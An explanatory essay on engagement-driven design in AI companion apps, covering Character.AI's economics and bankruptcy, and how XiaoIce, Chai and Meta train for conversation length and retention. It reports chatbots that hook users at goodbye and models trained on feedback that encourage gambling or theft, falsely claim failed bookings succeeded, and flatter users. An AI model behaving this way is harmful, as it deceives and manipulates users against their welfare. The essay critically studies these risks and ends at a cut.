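# Engagement-driven design in AI companion apps: user autonomy and dependence

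## AI companion apps, their users and their income

An AI companion app is designed mainly to give users a continuing, emotionally responsive relationship with a chatbot. The chatbot may play a friend, a romantic partner, a mentor or a fictional character, and users write or speak to it much as they would to someone they know. Most of these apps earn more when people talk longer and return more often. Critics argue that this gives developers a reason to build companions that people find hard to stop using, which reduces users' control over their own time, relationships and decisions. Whether that happens depends first on who uses the apps and how their use produces income.

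Microsoft released one of the earliest companions, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka opened to the public in 2017, gives each user a single companion and lets the user choose its name, looks and role, such as friend or spouse. Character.AI, which former Google researchers founded in 2021, instead offers a catalogue where users create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for other people to talk to, as Giella describes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The characters include celebrities and figures from films and games. Chai, Talkie (from the Chinese developer MiniMax) and PolyBuzz offer similar catalogues.

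General assistants such as ChatGPT run on the same kind of technology as companion apps, and plenty of people confide in them, but their developers mainly sell help with tasks. Companion app developers sell a relationship, so their apps open on a character with a name and a past, and the paid extras tend to be features that deepen the bond, such as a voice, pictures, a romantic mode or a longer memory. Character.AI is harder to classify. Its owner, Character Technologies, described it to a court as an AI "entertainment platform", as Bot Mutiny reported in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), and some of its users want an interactive story more than a friend. It still belongs among companion apps because so many people use it to keep up a long relationship with one character.

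### How developers make a companion

Every current AI companion runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the likely next word or piece of a word. To produce a reply, the software gives the model the conversation so far, picks one of the likely next pieces, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.

The character comes from a persona prompt, a description that the app places before the conversation, usually hidden from view. It gives the character's name, history, way of speaking and feelings about the user, often with a few lines of sample dialogue. The model continues whatever text it receives, so it responds in the character's voice. A user who creates a character on Character.AI is mostly writing a persona prompt.

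On its own, the model retains nothing between conversations and can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so companion apps keep a memory outside it. The app saves past messages or short notes from them, such as a sister's name or a job interview on Friday. Before the model writes its reply, the app looks up the relevant messages or notes and inserts them alongside the persona prompt. People talk with the same Character.AI characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

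Developers fine-tune a model by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations that users rated highly. This shifts the model's habits across every character at once, and can make replies warmer, more flirtatious, longer or more cautious without any change to the persona prompts. After Character.AI retired several popular models in favour of a set called Pipsqueak 2, one user quoted in 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* called the new model "lobotomized" and complained that it narrated action but seldom joined in the dialogue. ("Enshittification" is slang for making a product worse in order to earn more from it.) Because a companion can feel different even when its description stays the same, the company, not the user who wrote the character, has final control over how it behaves.

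### How many people use AI for company

Far more people use AI for company than use companion apps. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that 33% of a sample of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most had used general assistants. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, so many of the 33% were occasional users.

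Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend heavily on the question asked. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and media, surveyed 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion at least once and 52% used one a few times a month or more, but respondents could count personal conversations with general chatbots. When the Pew Research Center asked about particular purposes in autumn 2025, 12% of US teenagers said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. In the same survey, 9% used Character.AI and 59% used ChatGPT. The Pew answers are the better guide to how many teenagers rely on chatbots for emotional support, because the 72% mostly reflects curiosity.

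Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company held conversations from more than 21 million US accounts in November 2026, including 2.1 million registered to minors. Minors therefore held about a tenth of the accounts, though not every account belongs to an active user, and teenagers can enter a false date of birth. By then the company had barred under-18s from open-ended chats, a restriction it began to phase in during October 2025.

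### Where the money comes from

Companion apps took in $150 million through mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times their revenue in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). The money has three main sources. Many apps let people chat for free and charge a monthly subscription for more messages, better models or features such as voice. Some also sell individual items, such as virtual gifts, outfits or credits for generated pictures. Others show advertisements, mostly to people who do not pay.

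A subscription business depends heavily on churn, the rate at which users stop using or paying for a product, and a small reduction in churn can decide whether the company survives. If a steady share *c* of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscription lasts 1/*c* months and brings in *p*/*c* at a monthly price *p*. At $10 a month, the average subscriber brings in $50 over five months if churn is 20% a month, and $100 over ten months if it is 10%. If the company spent $40 on advertising to win that subscriber, halving churn raises what is left from $10 to $60, before any other costs.

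Longer use usually increases a companion app's income. Users who spend more time in the app see more advertisements and have more occasions to buy something, and more free users reach a limit and decide to pay. Companies track both time spent and cancellations, and people who talk to a companion often tend to cancel less. But getting people to use an app more will not necessarily reduce cancellations, because someone who already likes the app will both use it more and keep it longer.

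AI companion apps have a cost that older social apps hardly had. Every reply takes computing power, so a long conversation costs more than a short one. Suppose a user pays a flat fee of *s* dollars a month and talks for *h* hours, and each hour brings in *a* dollars of advertising and uses *k* dollars of computing. After computing costs, the company earns *s* + (*a* − *k*)*h* dollars a month from that user. For a subscriber who sees no advertisements, *a* is zero, and every extra hour lowers the company's profit unless it makes the person less likely to cancel. For a free user, *s* is zero, and longer use is profitable only if an hour of advertising brings in more than an hour of computing costs, or if the extra use leads to a later purchase.

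Companion apps differ in how much they earn from each user. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, an investment-research estimate, gives Character.AI about 20 million monthly users and only $30 million in recurring revenue, or $1.50 per user a year. Replika is much smaller but earns more from each user because it relies more on subscriptions. Sacra puts Chai's revenue at about $40 million. These figures come from an outside analyst and show revenue, not profit. Better evidence is now available for Character.AI, because its chief executive has had to describe the company's finances under oath.

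### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a US company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Three years earlier, investors had valued the company at $1 billion.

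Colin Adams, the chief executive of Character.AI, stated in a sworn declaration that the platform had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, calls that unusually high for any consumer app, but notes that Adams did not specify whether the figures date from before or after the company shut minors out of open-ended chats. Adams added that usage varies widely, so a minority of very heavy users may be raising the average.

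The company's revenue was also growing. Monthly subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. The company introduced advertising in mid-2025, and monthly advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million that July to $2.5 million in August 2026. It added in-app purchases in early 2026. Total revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, but the company still lost $8 to $9 million that month.

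Computing was the largest expense. The company spent $13.8 million a month on it in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to figures from the declaration that Bot Mutiny took from the news site 404 Media. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. Spending fell because the company moved its models to cheaper chips and began fine-tuning openly available models instead of developing its own from scratch. Even so, computing alone cost about 58 cents per monthly user in 2026, while revenue from all sources was 44 cents per user in August. Advertising did not cover the computing cost of free conversation. If only free users saw the advertisements, paying users would have to account for nearly two thirds of all hours on the platform for advertising to cover that cost.

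The company attributed its failure to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), its statement to users. Its lawyers told the court that high costs, together with possible liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators, had left it without enough cash to continue in its present form. Families of teenage users had sued it, and by Rijo's account of the declaration, the lawsuits and the regulators' attention also scared off investors, on whose money the company had always depended.

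*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. The figures support this. The company spent $19.7 million on salaries and benefits from January to August. Together with computing, that comes to about $9.5 million a month, some $4 million more than the company earned in August, even excluding legal fees. Free computing would not have been enough either, since taking $7 million off the August loss still leaves the company $1 to $2 million short. Koebler treats the case as an early sign of a wider AI bubble, but one firm with an unusual number of lawsuits and a mostly free product is weak evidence for that.

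Disney, which a year earlier had demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters, opened the bidding with $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims. Disney did not offer to run the app, and Character.AI warned that it would shut the platform down if nobody else offered to run it. A second bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, appeared in November. It offered $10 million in cash for the platform and agreed to take on some liabilities. It had been registered one day before Character.AI chose its bid. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected because the proposed terms placed no limits on what a buyer could do with users' private chats.

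Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney won its licence at the original $20 million, as the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, $24.7 million of the winning bid was cash, and the buyer belongs to a fund of the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories are to move to the new owner so that they can carry on where they left off, but the accounts of under-18s will not be transferred. On 6 December 2026 neither deal was final. The court had set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to close both sales around the end of the month.

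Character.AI was not profitable even with people using it for two hours a day, so a companion company does not grow richer with every extra minute of use. It still has a narrower incentive to keep people talking. When Character.AI ran short of money, it turned to advertising, which earns more the longer people stay, and to in-app purchases, which depend on people caring enough about a character to spend money on it. It also cut the cost of each reply, which makes long conversations cheaper to provide. A developer under that kind of financial pressure benefits much more from subscribers who cannot bring themselves to cancel than from people who chat idly and will never pay.

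## How engagement is measured and trained for

Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in messages, minutes, sessions or return visits. These counts don't directly measure how much someone cares about a character, but the app records them automatically and developers can compare them within hours of changing the chatbot. This makes engagement an easy target.

Satisfaction, unlike engagement, is the user's own opinion of the product. Usefulness is how well the product does what the user came for, and welfare is how well the user's life goes overall, including sleep, health and friendships. Suppose someone nervous about a job interview talks to a companion until three in the morning. Their engagement is high, and they may well give every reply the top rating. They may also go to bed as nervous as before and do badly in the interview because they are tired. The company would have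 to ask users about their satisfaction, and follow their lives outside the app for months to learn about their welfare.

*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) contrasts assistants such as Siri, which developers build to finish a task and end the conversation quickly, with social chatbots, which bring up new topics to keep it going. If setting an alarm takes twelve messages, the assistant is working poorly. A twelve-message conversation with a companion might be a pleasant chat, an argument or a misunderstanding, and the message count doesn't distinguish between them.

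### XiaoIce and conversation turns per session

Shum and his colleagues, who worked on XiaoIce at Microsoft, proposed judging social chatbots by conversation turns per session (CPS). A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. A user with sessions of 10, 20 and 39 turns has an average CPS of 23.

*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft made conversation-turns per session (CPS) the system's objective. The paper treats a conversation as a series of decisions in which the software picks a skill at each turn, such as casual chat, music or comforting, and then a reply within that skill. The best policy for making these choices is the one with the highest expected CPS. In practice, the team pursued this goal by trial and error, releasing a new skill nearly every week and keeping what worked.

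Microsoft averaged XiaoIce's expected conversation-turns per session (CPS) over one to six months and also tracked the number of active users, because developers can easily inflate CPS for a day. A chatbot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" will often get one more message, but people soon stop coming back to it. Measuring over months also changed what counted as an improvement. A skill that reports the weather or dims the lights shortens the conversation, but Zhou and colleagues kept such skills because they expected these to strengthen the user's bond with XiaoIce.

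XiaoIce's average conversation-turns per session (CPS) rose from 5 at its launch in May 2014 to 23 in August 2016. It was still 23 in July 2018, when XiaoIce had 660 million active users. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in Microsoft's user study, but this is weak evidence that people preferred XiaoIce, since a human friend eventually has to stop talking to do something else. The rise also can't be attributed to any one change, because Microsoft altered the models, added voice and entered new countries over the same period.

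The longest text conversation on record, with a user in China, lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns, or about four a minute. Microsoft set a 30-minute timeout on each session to make people take short breaks, which Zhou and colleagues say was for the user's health. So the designers recognised that more turns could be bad for a user, but they added a separate limit without changing the objective.

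### How Chai trained for longer conversations

Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, trained a model to pick the replies that keep people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method in enough detail to follow step by step. The method is less outdated than the chatbot, which ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Chai had fine-tuned GPT-J on novels because ordinary conversation data made its replies bland.

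Chai's main measure was mean conversation length, or MCL, which is nearly the same as CPS. If |*C*| is the number of user messages in a conversation *C*, then for a set of *m* conversations

MCL = (|*C*₁| + |*C*₂| + … + |*C*ₘ|) / *m*.

A few very long conversations can dominate the average conversation length. On 25 October 2022, half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Because such long conversations make the average vary widely from sample to sample, Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. Their figures for conversation length therefore exclude the longest conversations, where a concern about overuse would begin.

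Retention is the measure companies ultimately care about. Day-*X* retention is the share of users who use the chatbot on the *X*th day after their first conversation. If 1,000 people start on the same day and 80 of them chat on day 30, day-30 retention is 8%. Measuring this takes a month, and each user in the test has to stay on the same version of the chatbot throughout. Chai therefore used conversation length for quick comparisons and kept retention tests for promising models.

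To train anything, Chai needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to label millions of them would have been slow and expensive, so the company took labels from what users did next. A reply counts as engaging, and gets the label 1, if the user sends at least *K* more messages after it. Otherwise it gets 0. The last *K* replies in any conversation therefore always get 0. In a conversation where the user and the chatbot each send six messages, with the user going first, the labels are:

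| Chatbot reply | User messages after it | Label if *K* = 1 | Label if *K* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *K* = 2, the user's departure counts against the fifth reply too. Chai found that this worked better than *K* = 1 and that higher values did not help further, although the paper has "X%" where the size of the gain should be.

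Some of these labels are wrong. If a user stops chatting because their bus arrives, the last reply gets a 0 however good it was. Such accidents matter little over millions of conversations, because they happen after good and bad replies alike. Errors matter more when the reply itself causes the ending. Replies that settle the user's problem or wish them good night tend to end the conversation, so they will get more zeros than replies that raise a new question.

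Chai then trained a reward model, a model that scores a chatbot's replies. It takes a candidate reply *r* and the recent conversation and estimates the probability that the label *y* would be 1:

*R*(*r*) = P(*y* = 1, given *r* and the conversation so far).

The last step is best-of-*N* selection. The chatbot generates *N* replies to the same message, the reward model scores each one, and the app sends only the reply with the highest score.

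Imagine that a user writes that it is bedtime and they have work at seven. With *N* = 4, the candidates might be these (the replies and scores are invented):

- "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow." Score: 0.22
- "Good night! Tell me how it went." Score: 0.35
- "Before you go, what are you most worried about?" Score: 0.71
- "Already? There's something I've been wanting to tell you." Score: 0.78

The app can send a reply that keeps a user up late even if nobody at the company has written a rule to do so and the persona prompt describes a thoughtful friend. It chooses replies using a score that estimates whether more messages will follow, and that score does not account for the user's sleep.

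Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate replies can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal without changing the underlying model. Suppose one in ten of the model's replies contains a hook, and replies with hooks always score highest. With four candidates, the chance that at least one contains a hook is 1 − 0.9⁴, so the user sees a hook 34% of the time. With sixteen candidates, the figure is 81%.

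Chai settled on generating four candidate replies at a time. Increasing the number to 16 raised mean conversation length (MCL) by about a further 14%, but it also quadrupled the computing needed for each reply. Slower replies also shortened conversations, with MCL falling by 3% when Chai added an artificial one-second delay.

### What the live tests found

Chai tested its reward models by randomly assigning users to its chatbot with or without one. Most comparisons of conversation length took about twelve hours, while the retention tests followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. Irvine and colleagues report that reward models increased mean conversation length by up to 70% and day-30 retention by more than 30%. Both are relative increases, so a 30% gain would raise retention from 8% to 10.4%, for example.

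Chai trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million labelled replies, and each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in mean conversation length (MCL). A tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added only about 5 points. Users supply the labels by continuing or leaving a conversation, so an app with more users can collect more labels and train a better reward model.

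Random assignment makes it very likely that the reward models caused these gains. It does not tell us why people stayed.

### Whether people talk longer because they enjoy it

Irvine and colleagues reasonably assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. But their labels depend on the reverse, that people who talk for longer have found the replies captivating. People might instead keep talking because they are annoyed or still waiting for a direct answer.

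Chai's own results are evidence against using length as a measure of enjoyment. In one thirty-day test, the company compared reward models trained on different labels. One predicted whether the user would continue. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing "retry" to get a different one, which is a fairly direct sign of dissatisfaction. A third combined the two.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
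|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it improved retention about twice as much as training for length did. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, the test that measured both length and retention does not support the paper's summary, which presents the 30% gain in retention as a result of the 70% gain in length.

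Star ratings were even less closely related to conversation length. Chai asked users to rate about one reply in twenty, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies raised mean conversation length by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. A model trained to predict replies with at least three stars, and so to avoid those users disliked, raised it by nearly 10%.

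In a test outside the company, choosing replies that users were likely to answer made a chatbot more controversial and less friendly. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a public research chatbot from Meta. They trained a scoring model on whether the user answered, which is Chai's label with *K* = 1, and used it to choose among 20 candidate replies. The share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke people into answering. Human judges liked the chosen replies no better than BlenderBot's usual ones. When the researchers trained on signs of joy in the user's next message instead, controversial replies fell to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%, and the judges preferred the chosen replies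 to the usual ones.

The same experiment offers some support for Chai's assumption. Training on whether the user wrote back at least 20 words gave the largest improvement in the judges' preferences, so the effort people put into a conversation is related to its quality. But this training also produced as many unfriendly replies as training on whether the user answered at all.

Enjoyment and return visits are also weakly linked. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who marked replies from Meta's general assistant with a heart on their first day. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the person was still active in the second week. Liking a chatbot is one reason to return to it, but the weak link leaves room for many others.

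### What companies optimise now

The best-known companion companies have published little about their training. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) call the methods of Character.AI and Replika opaque. Chai, however, states its aims openly. In a 2025 company statement carried by the American television station WFMJ, it credits its training methods with more engaging conversations and higher day-30 retention. Its research page, *CHAI's Applied Research*, says that "monetization and engagement" rise when its AI improves.

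According to *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* by MiniMax, the developer of Talkie, the company judged new models until mid-2024 by how long users kept using the app, how much time they spent in it and how many turns they took. It now has a large team of paid annotators who use the app as ordinary users would, and it trains on their behaviour after filtering out noise and low-quality replies. The company found that training on raw signals, such as turns or likes, pushed models towards controversial or "clickbait" content, much as Pang and colleagues had found with BlenderBot.

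Engagement is still part of the target. MiniMax treats session length as a good predictor of satisfaction, and a better one than the number of turns, but does not explain how it measured satisfaction. Its test for new models also penalises replies that lack "hooks" inviting the user to answer. Hooks may be ordinary good writing in a role-playing story, where a scene with no opening for the other player is dull, but they can also make it harder for someone who wants to go to bed to end the conversation.

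The fullest recent account comes from Meta, which lets people create and share AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues say their goal is to improve the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the share of periods (days, in the example below) in which a user engages, averaged over everyone in the test. Depth is the total amount of engagement divided by the number of people who engaged at all, though the paper does not specify what it adds up. Suppose that in a week one user chats every day and sends 200 messages, another sends 10 messages on a single day and a third never opens the app. Breadth is (7/7 + 1/7 + 0)/3, or 0.38, and depth is 210/2, or 105 messages. If the second user stops using the app, breadth falls to 0.33 but depth rises to 200, so a company that tracked only depth could mistake the loss of its casual users for success.

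Meta repeats a training cycle that Chai had only planned. Annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one, and Meta trains a reward model on their choices. It then generates several replies to real users' messages, fine-tunes the chatbot on those the reward model scores highest, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. After a week-long live test, Meta uses the new version's conversations in the next round. Because this training builds the preference into the model, the app doesn't have to generate and discard extra replies for every message, as Chai's did.

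Between August 2024 and April 2025, seven of the eight versions that Meta released increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. With the exception, version 12, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed, even though the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, far more often than usual. Training had raised the score in ways that did not appeal to people, including heavy use of emojis. Meta now aims for a rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. This rule catches versions that score well but fail to hold users, so it would miss a version that held them and left them worse off. Nie and colleagues report on safety checks and on how well characters follow their creators' instructions, but give no measure of how users fared.

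Nie and colleagues at Meta trained one model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, a signal closely related to Chai's, and another to predict a thumbs-up. They used both to help select training examples but kept them out of reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could raise these scores without giving better replies. For instance, people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so training directly on thumbs-ups rewards flattery.

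Meta's work on its general assistant shows how the choice of training signal can change an assistant's behaviour. Han and colleagues trained the assistant partly to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one reply in a thousand. The version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But people tend to leave a heart when they sign off, and the assistant began saying goodbye too early. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, follow-up questions fell by about half, and the assistant's helpfulness score dropped by 16%. A reward model trained on whether people reply would instead have pushed the assistant towards more questions and fewer goodbyes.

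## How training for engagement can turn against the user

A developer can make a companion worse for its users without meaning to. The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies gain when people use their companions more.
2. They train models, and choose between versions, by signals of use or approval, such as messages sent, return visits or thumbs-ups.
3. Some replies raise those signals without helping the user.
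4. Training that rewards the signals makes such replies more common.
5. So the companion drifts away from its users' interests, even if nobody at the company intends it.

The argument does not settle how far the companion drifts. One that started out helpful could lose some of its value and still do people good. Nor does it cover features that companies choose on purpose. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on language models in mental-health support, counts human-like cues and a warm manner as deliberate choices, but suggests that sycophancy may emerge from training. (Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant.)

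### Whether companies gain from use and train for it

The first premise is too strong if "use" means minutes spent in the app, as Character.AI's losses show. Companies gain more reliably when people come back and keep paying.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI denies trying to hold people's attention and says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It argues that its interests match its users', because people who get real help will keep subscribing. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a measure of engagement too, and they don't distinguish someone who comes back every night because the chats help from someone who comes back because they can't sleep without one. OpenAI's standard also suits a tax question better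 than a companion, since a person who wants company has no task to finish.

Companion developers have been more open about wanting engagement. Chai, MiniMax and Meta all include it in their targets, so the second premise is well documented for these three.

Character.AI and Replika have published much less, so outsiders have to infer what the companies optimise from how their chatbots behave. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains a set of observed choices, to real conversations in which users were vulnerable. It compares Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Character.AI's replies followed no dominant strategy, probably because the data mixed many user-created characters. The method finds a reward that fits the behaviour, which need not be the one the developer used. If a chatbot soothes a distressed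 user, the cause could be training for engagement, training for kindness or a line in the persona prompt. The audit therefore can't show what either company optimises. An earlier audit of six popular companion apps, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), found recurring manipulative replies when users said goodbye, so some apps do behave as if they were built to prolong conversations.

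A company that ignored time spent could still train its model on flawed signals. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, points to the standard practice of asking people which of two replies is better. People answer within a single session, so they favour whatever feels supportive at that moment. It is hard to find out whether the advice worked out a month later, and hard to turn that outcome into a score for one reply.

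### Why longer use can leave people no better off

The third premise requires an explanation of why anyone would keep using something that does them no good. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. A host who considers only how much has been eaten will refill the bowl in either case.

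Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having a reflective self, which weighs up whether the time is well spent, and an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. They assume the platform's operators want to make people happy, so any harm comes from misreading what people do. They wrote the model for feeds of posts or videos, but it can also apply to a companion app if the companion's replies are treated as the items in the feed.

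Each reply gives the reflective self an average value *v* while the chat still interests it, and costs *W*, the value of what the person could have been doing instead. After each reply, the interest continues with probability *q*, so the useful part of the conversation lasts 1/(1 − *q*) replies on average. With probability *p*, a reply also catches the impulsive self, and the user carries on without considering whether to stop. Once the useful part is over, this holds the user for another *p*/(1 − *p*) replies on average, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". The expected length of a session, *T*, and its net benefit to the user, *S*, are

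*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If *S* would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Take *q* = 0.9, *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1. The useful part then lasts ten replies, each worth 0.5 more than the alternative. Suppose the developer makes the replies more moreish and changes nothing else:

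| Moreishness (*p*) | Replies per session (*T*) | Net benefit (*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A developer who measures session length sees only the middle column, where every change looks like an improvement until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds in general when only moreishness varies. As long as the user still gets some benefit, a small increase in moreishness lengthens the session, so sessions are longest when the benefit has fallen to zero.

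Suppose the developer instead makes the replies interesting for longer, raising *q* to 14/15 and leaving *p* at zero. Sessions again grow from 10 replies to 15, but the net benefit rises from 5 to 7.5. The developer can't tell from session length alone which of the two has happened.

Session length can be a misleading measure of benefit even when the user has no impulsive self. If the companion pads its advice, raising *q* to 0.95 and lowering *v* to 1.2, a session lasts 20 replies and the benefit drops from 5 to 4. The user stays because the help is still worth having, but gets it more slowly.

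Engagement is a good guide to benefit when no replies are very moreish and all have roughly equal value. Some moreishness can even be welcome, because a gripping story is often more enjoyable, so benefit may rise with engagement at first and fall only later. The model therefore supports the third premise as a possibility, and how often it holds for companions depends on their replies.

Chai's tests fit the model fairly well. The training that lengthened conversations most did least for retention, as one would expect if some of the extra length came from impulse, since the reflective self decides whether to come back. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* often tried to limit their conversations, and reported that the chatbot resisted their attempts to stop. One noted that "every chat ends with a series of questions". Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that one sign of moreishness can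 be a rise in the number of people who choose to limit themselves. The participants' accounts are self-reported, however, and don't show how common the experience is.

Companions differ from feeds in ways that could make the problem smaller or larger. A video feed can play the next clip automatically, while a companion's user usually has to write something. In an extension of their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that making an active choice interrupts the impulsive self, and typing a message may do the same. But their basic model draws every item from the same pool, whatever the user has just done. A companion responds to the user's last message and may remember earlier ones, so it has more ways to find what keeps a particular person talking. The model also leaves out habits, and habits could make it harder for the reflective self to stay away.

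#### How far churn protects users

In the model, a company that wastes people's time loses users only when their net benefit falls below zero. A developer might cite this churn as a safeguard, but the user in the table loses the whole benefit of 5 before leaving.

The strength of this protection depends on *W*, the value of the alternatives. If a rival app or a free evening with friends raises *W* from 1 to 1.2, the longest session the user will tolerate falls from 15 replies to 12.5. For someone with little else to do, *W* might be 0.5, which makes the longest session 30 replies, 20 of which don't benefit the user. Churn therefore restrains a companion app less when its users are lonely than when they have plenty of other company.

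Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that developers look beyond session length by asking users how long they had wanted to stay and checking whether fewer people open the app as sessions get longer. They also suggest inserting breaks, which give people who have stayed on impulse a chance to leave but make little difference to those still getting something out of the conversation. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and the share of people who leave when a reminder appears would be useful evidence of how often people keep using ChatGPT on impulse.

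### Whether training finds the harmful replies

Training can only reinforce replies that the model produces, so a harmful reply that would earn a high score may never become common. Developers train their models not to encourage theft or drug use, so there may be very few replies of that kind to reinforce. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on users' approval would lead models to produce such replies anyway.

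The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In each round, it talked with users simulated by a language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model to produce replies more like the good examples and less like the bad ones. KTO doesn't need two answers to the same message, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that real apps collect. They repeated the cycle with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

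Williams and colleagues did this in four settings, with about 128,000 different openings in all:

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as drink, gamble or steal | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | A request for a flight, hotel, table or ticket, which the booking tool fails to make | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
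| Advice on an action | Doubts about trying something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The original model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist addicted to scratch cards considered taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan "clever" and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing.

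#### Harm aimed at a small minority

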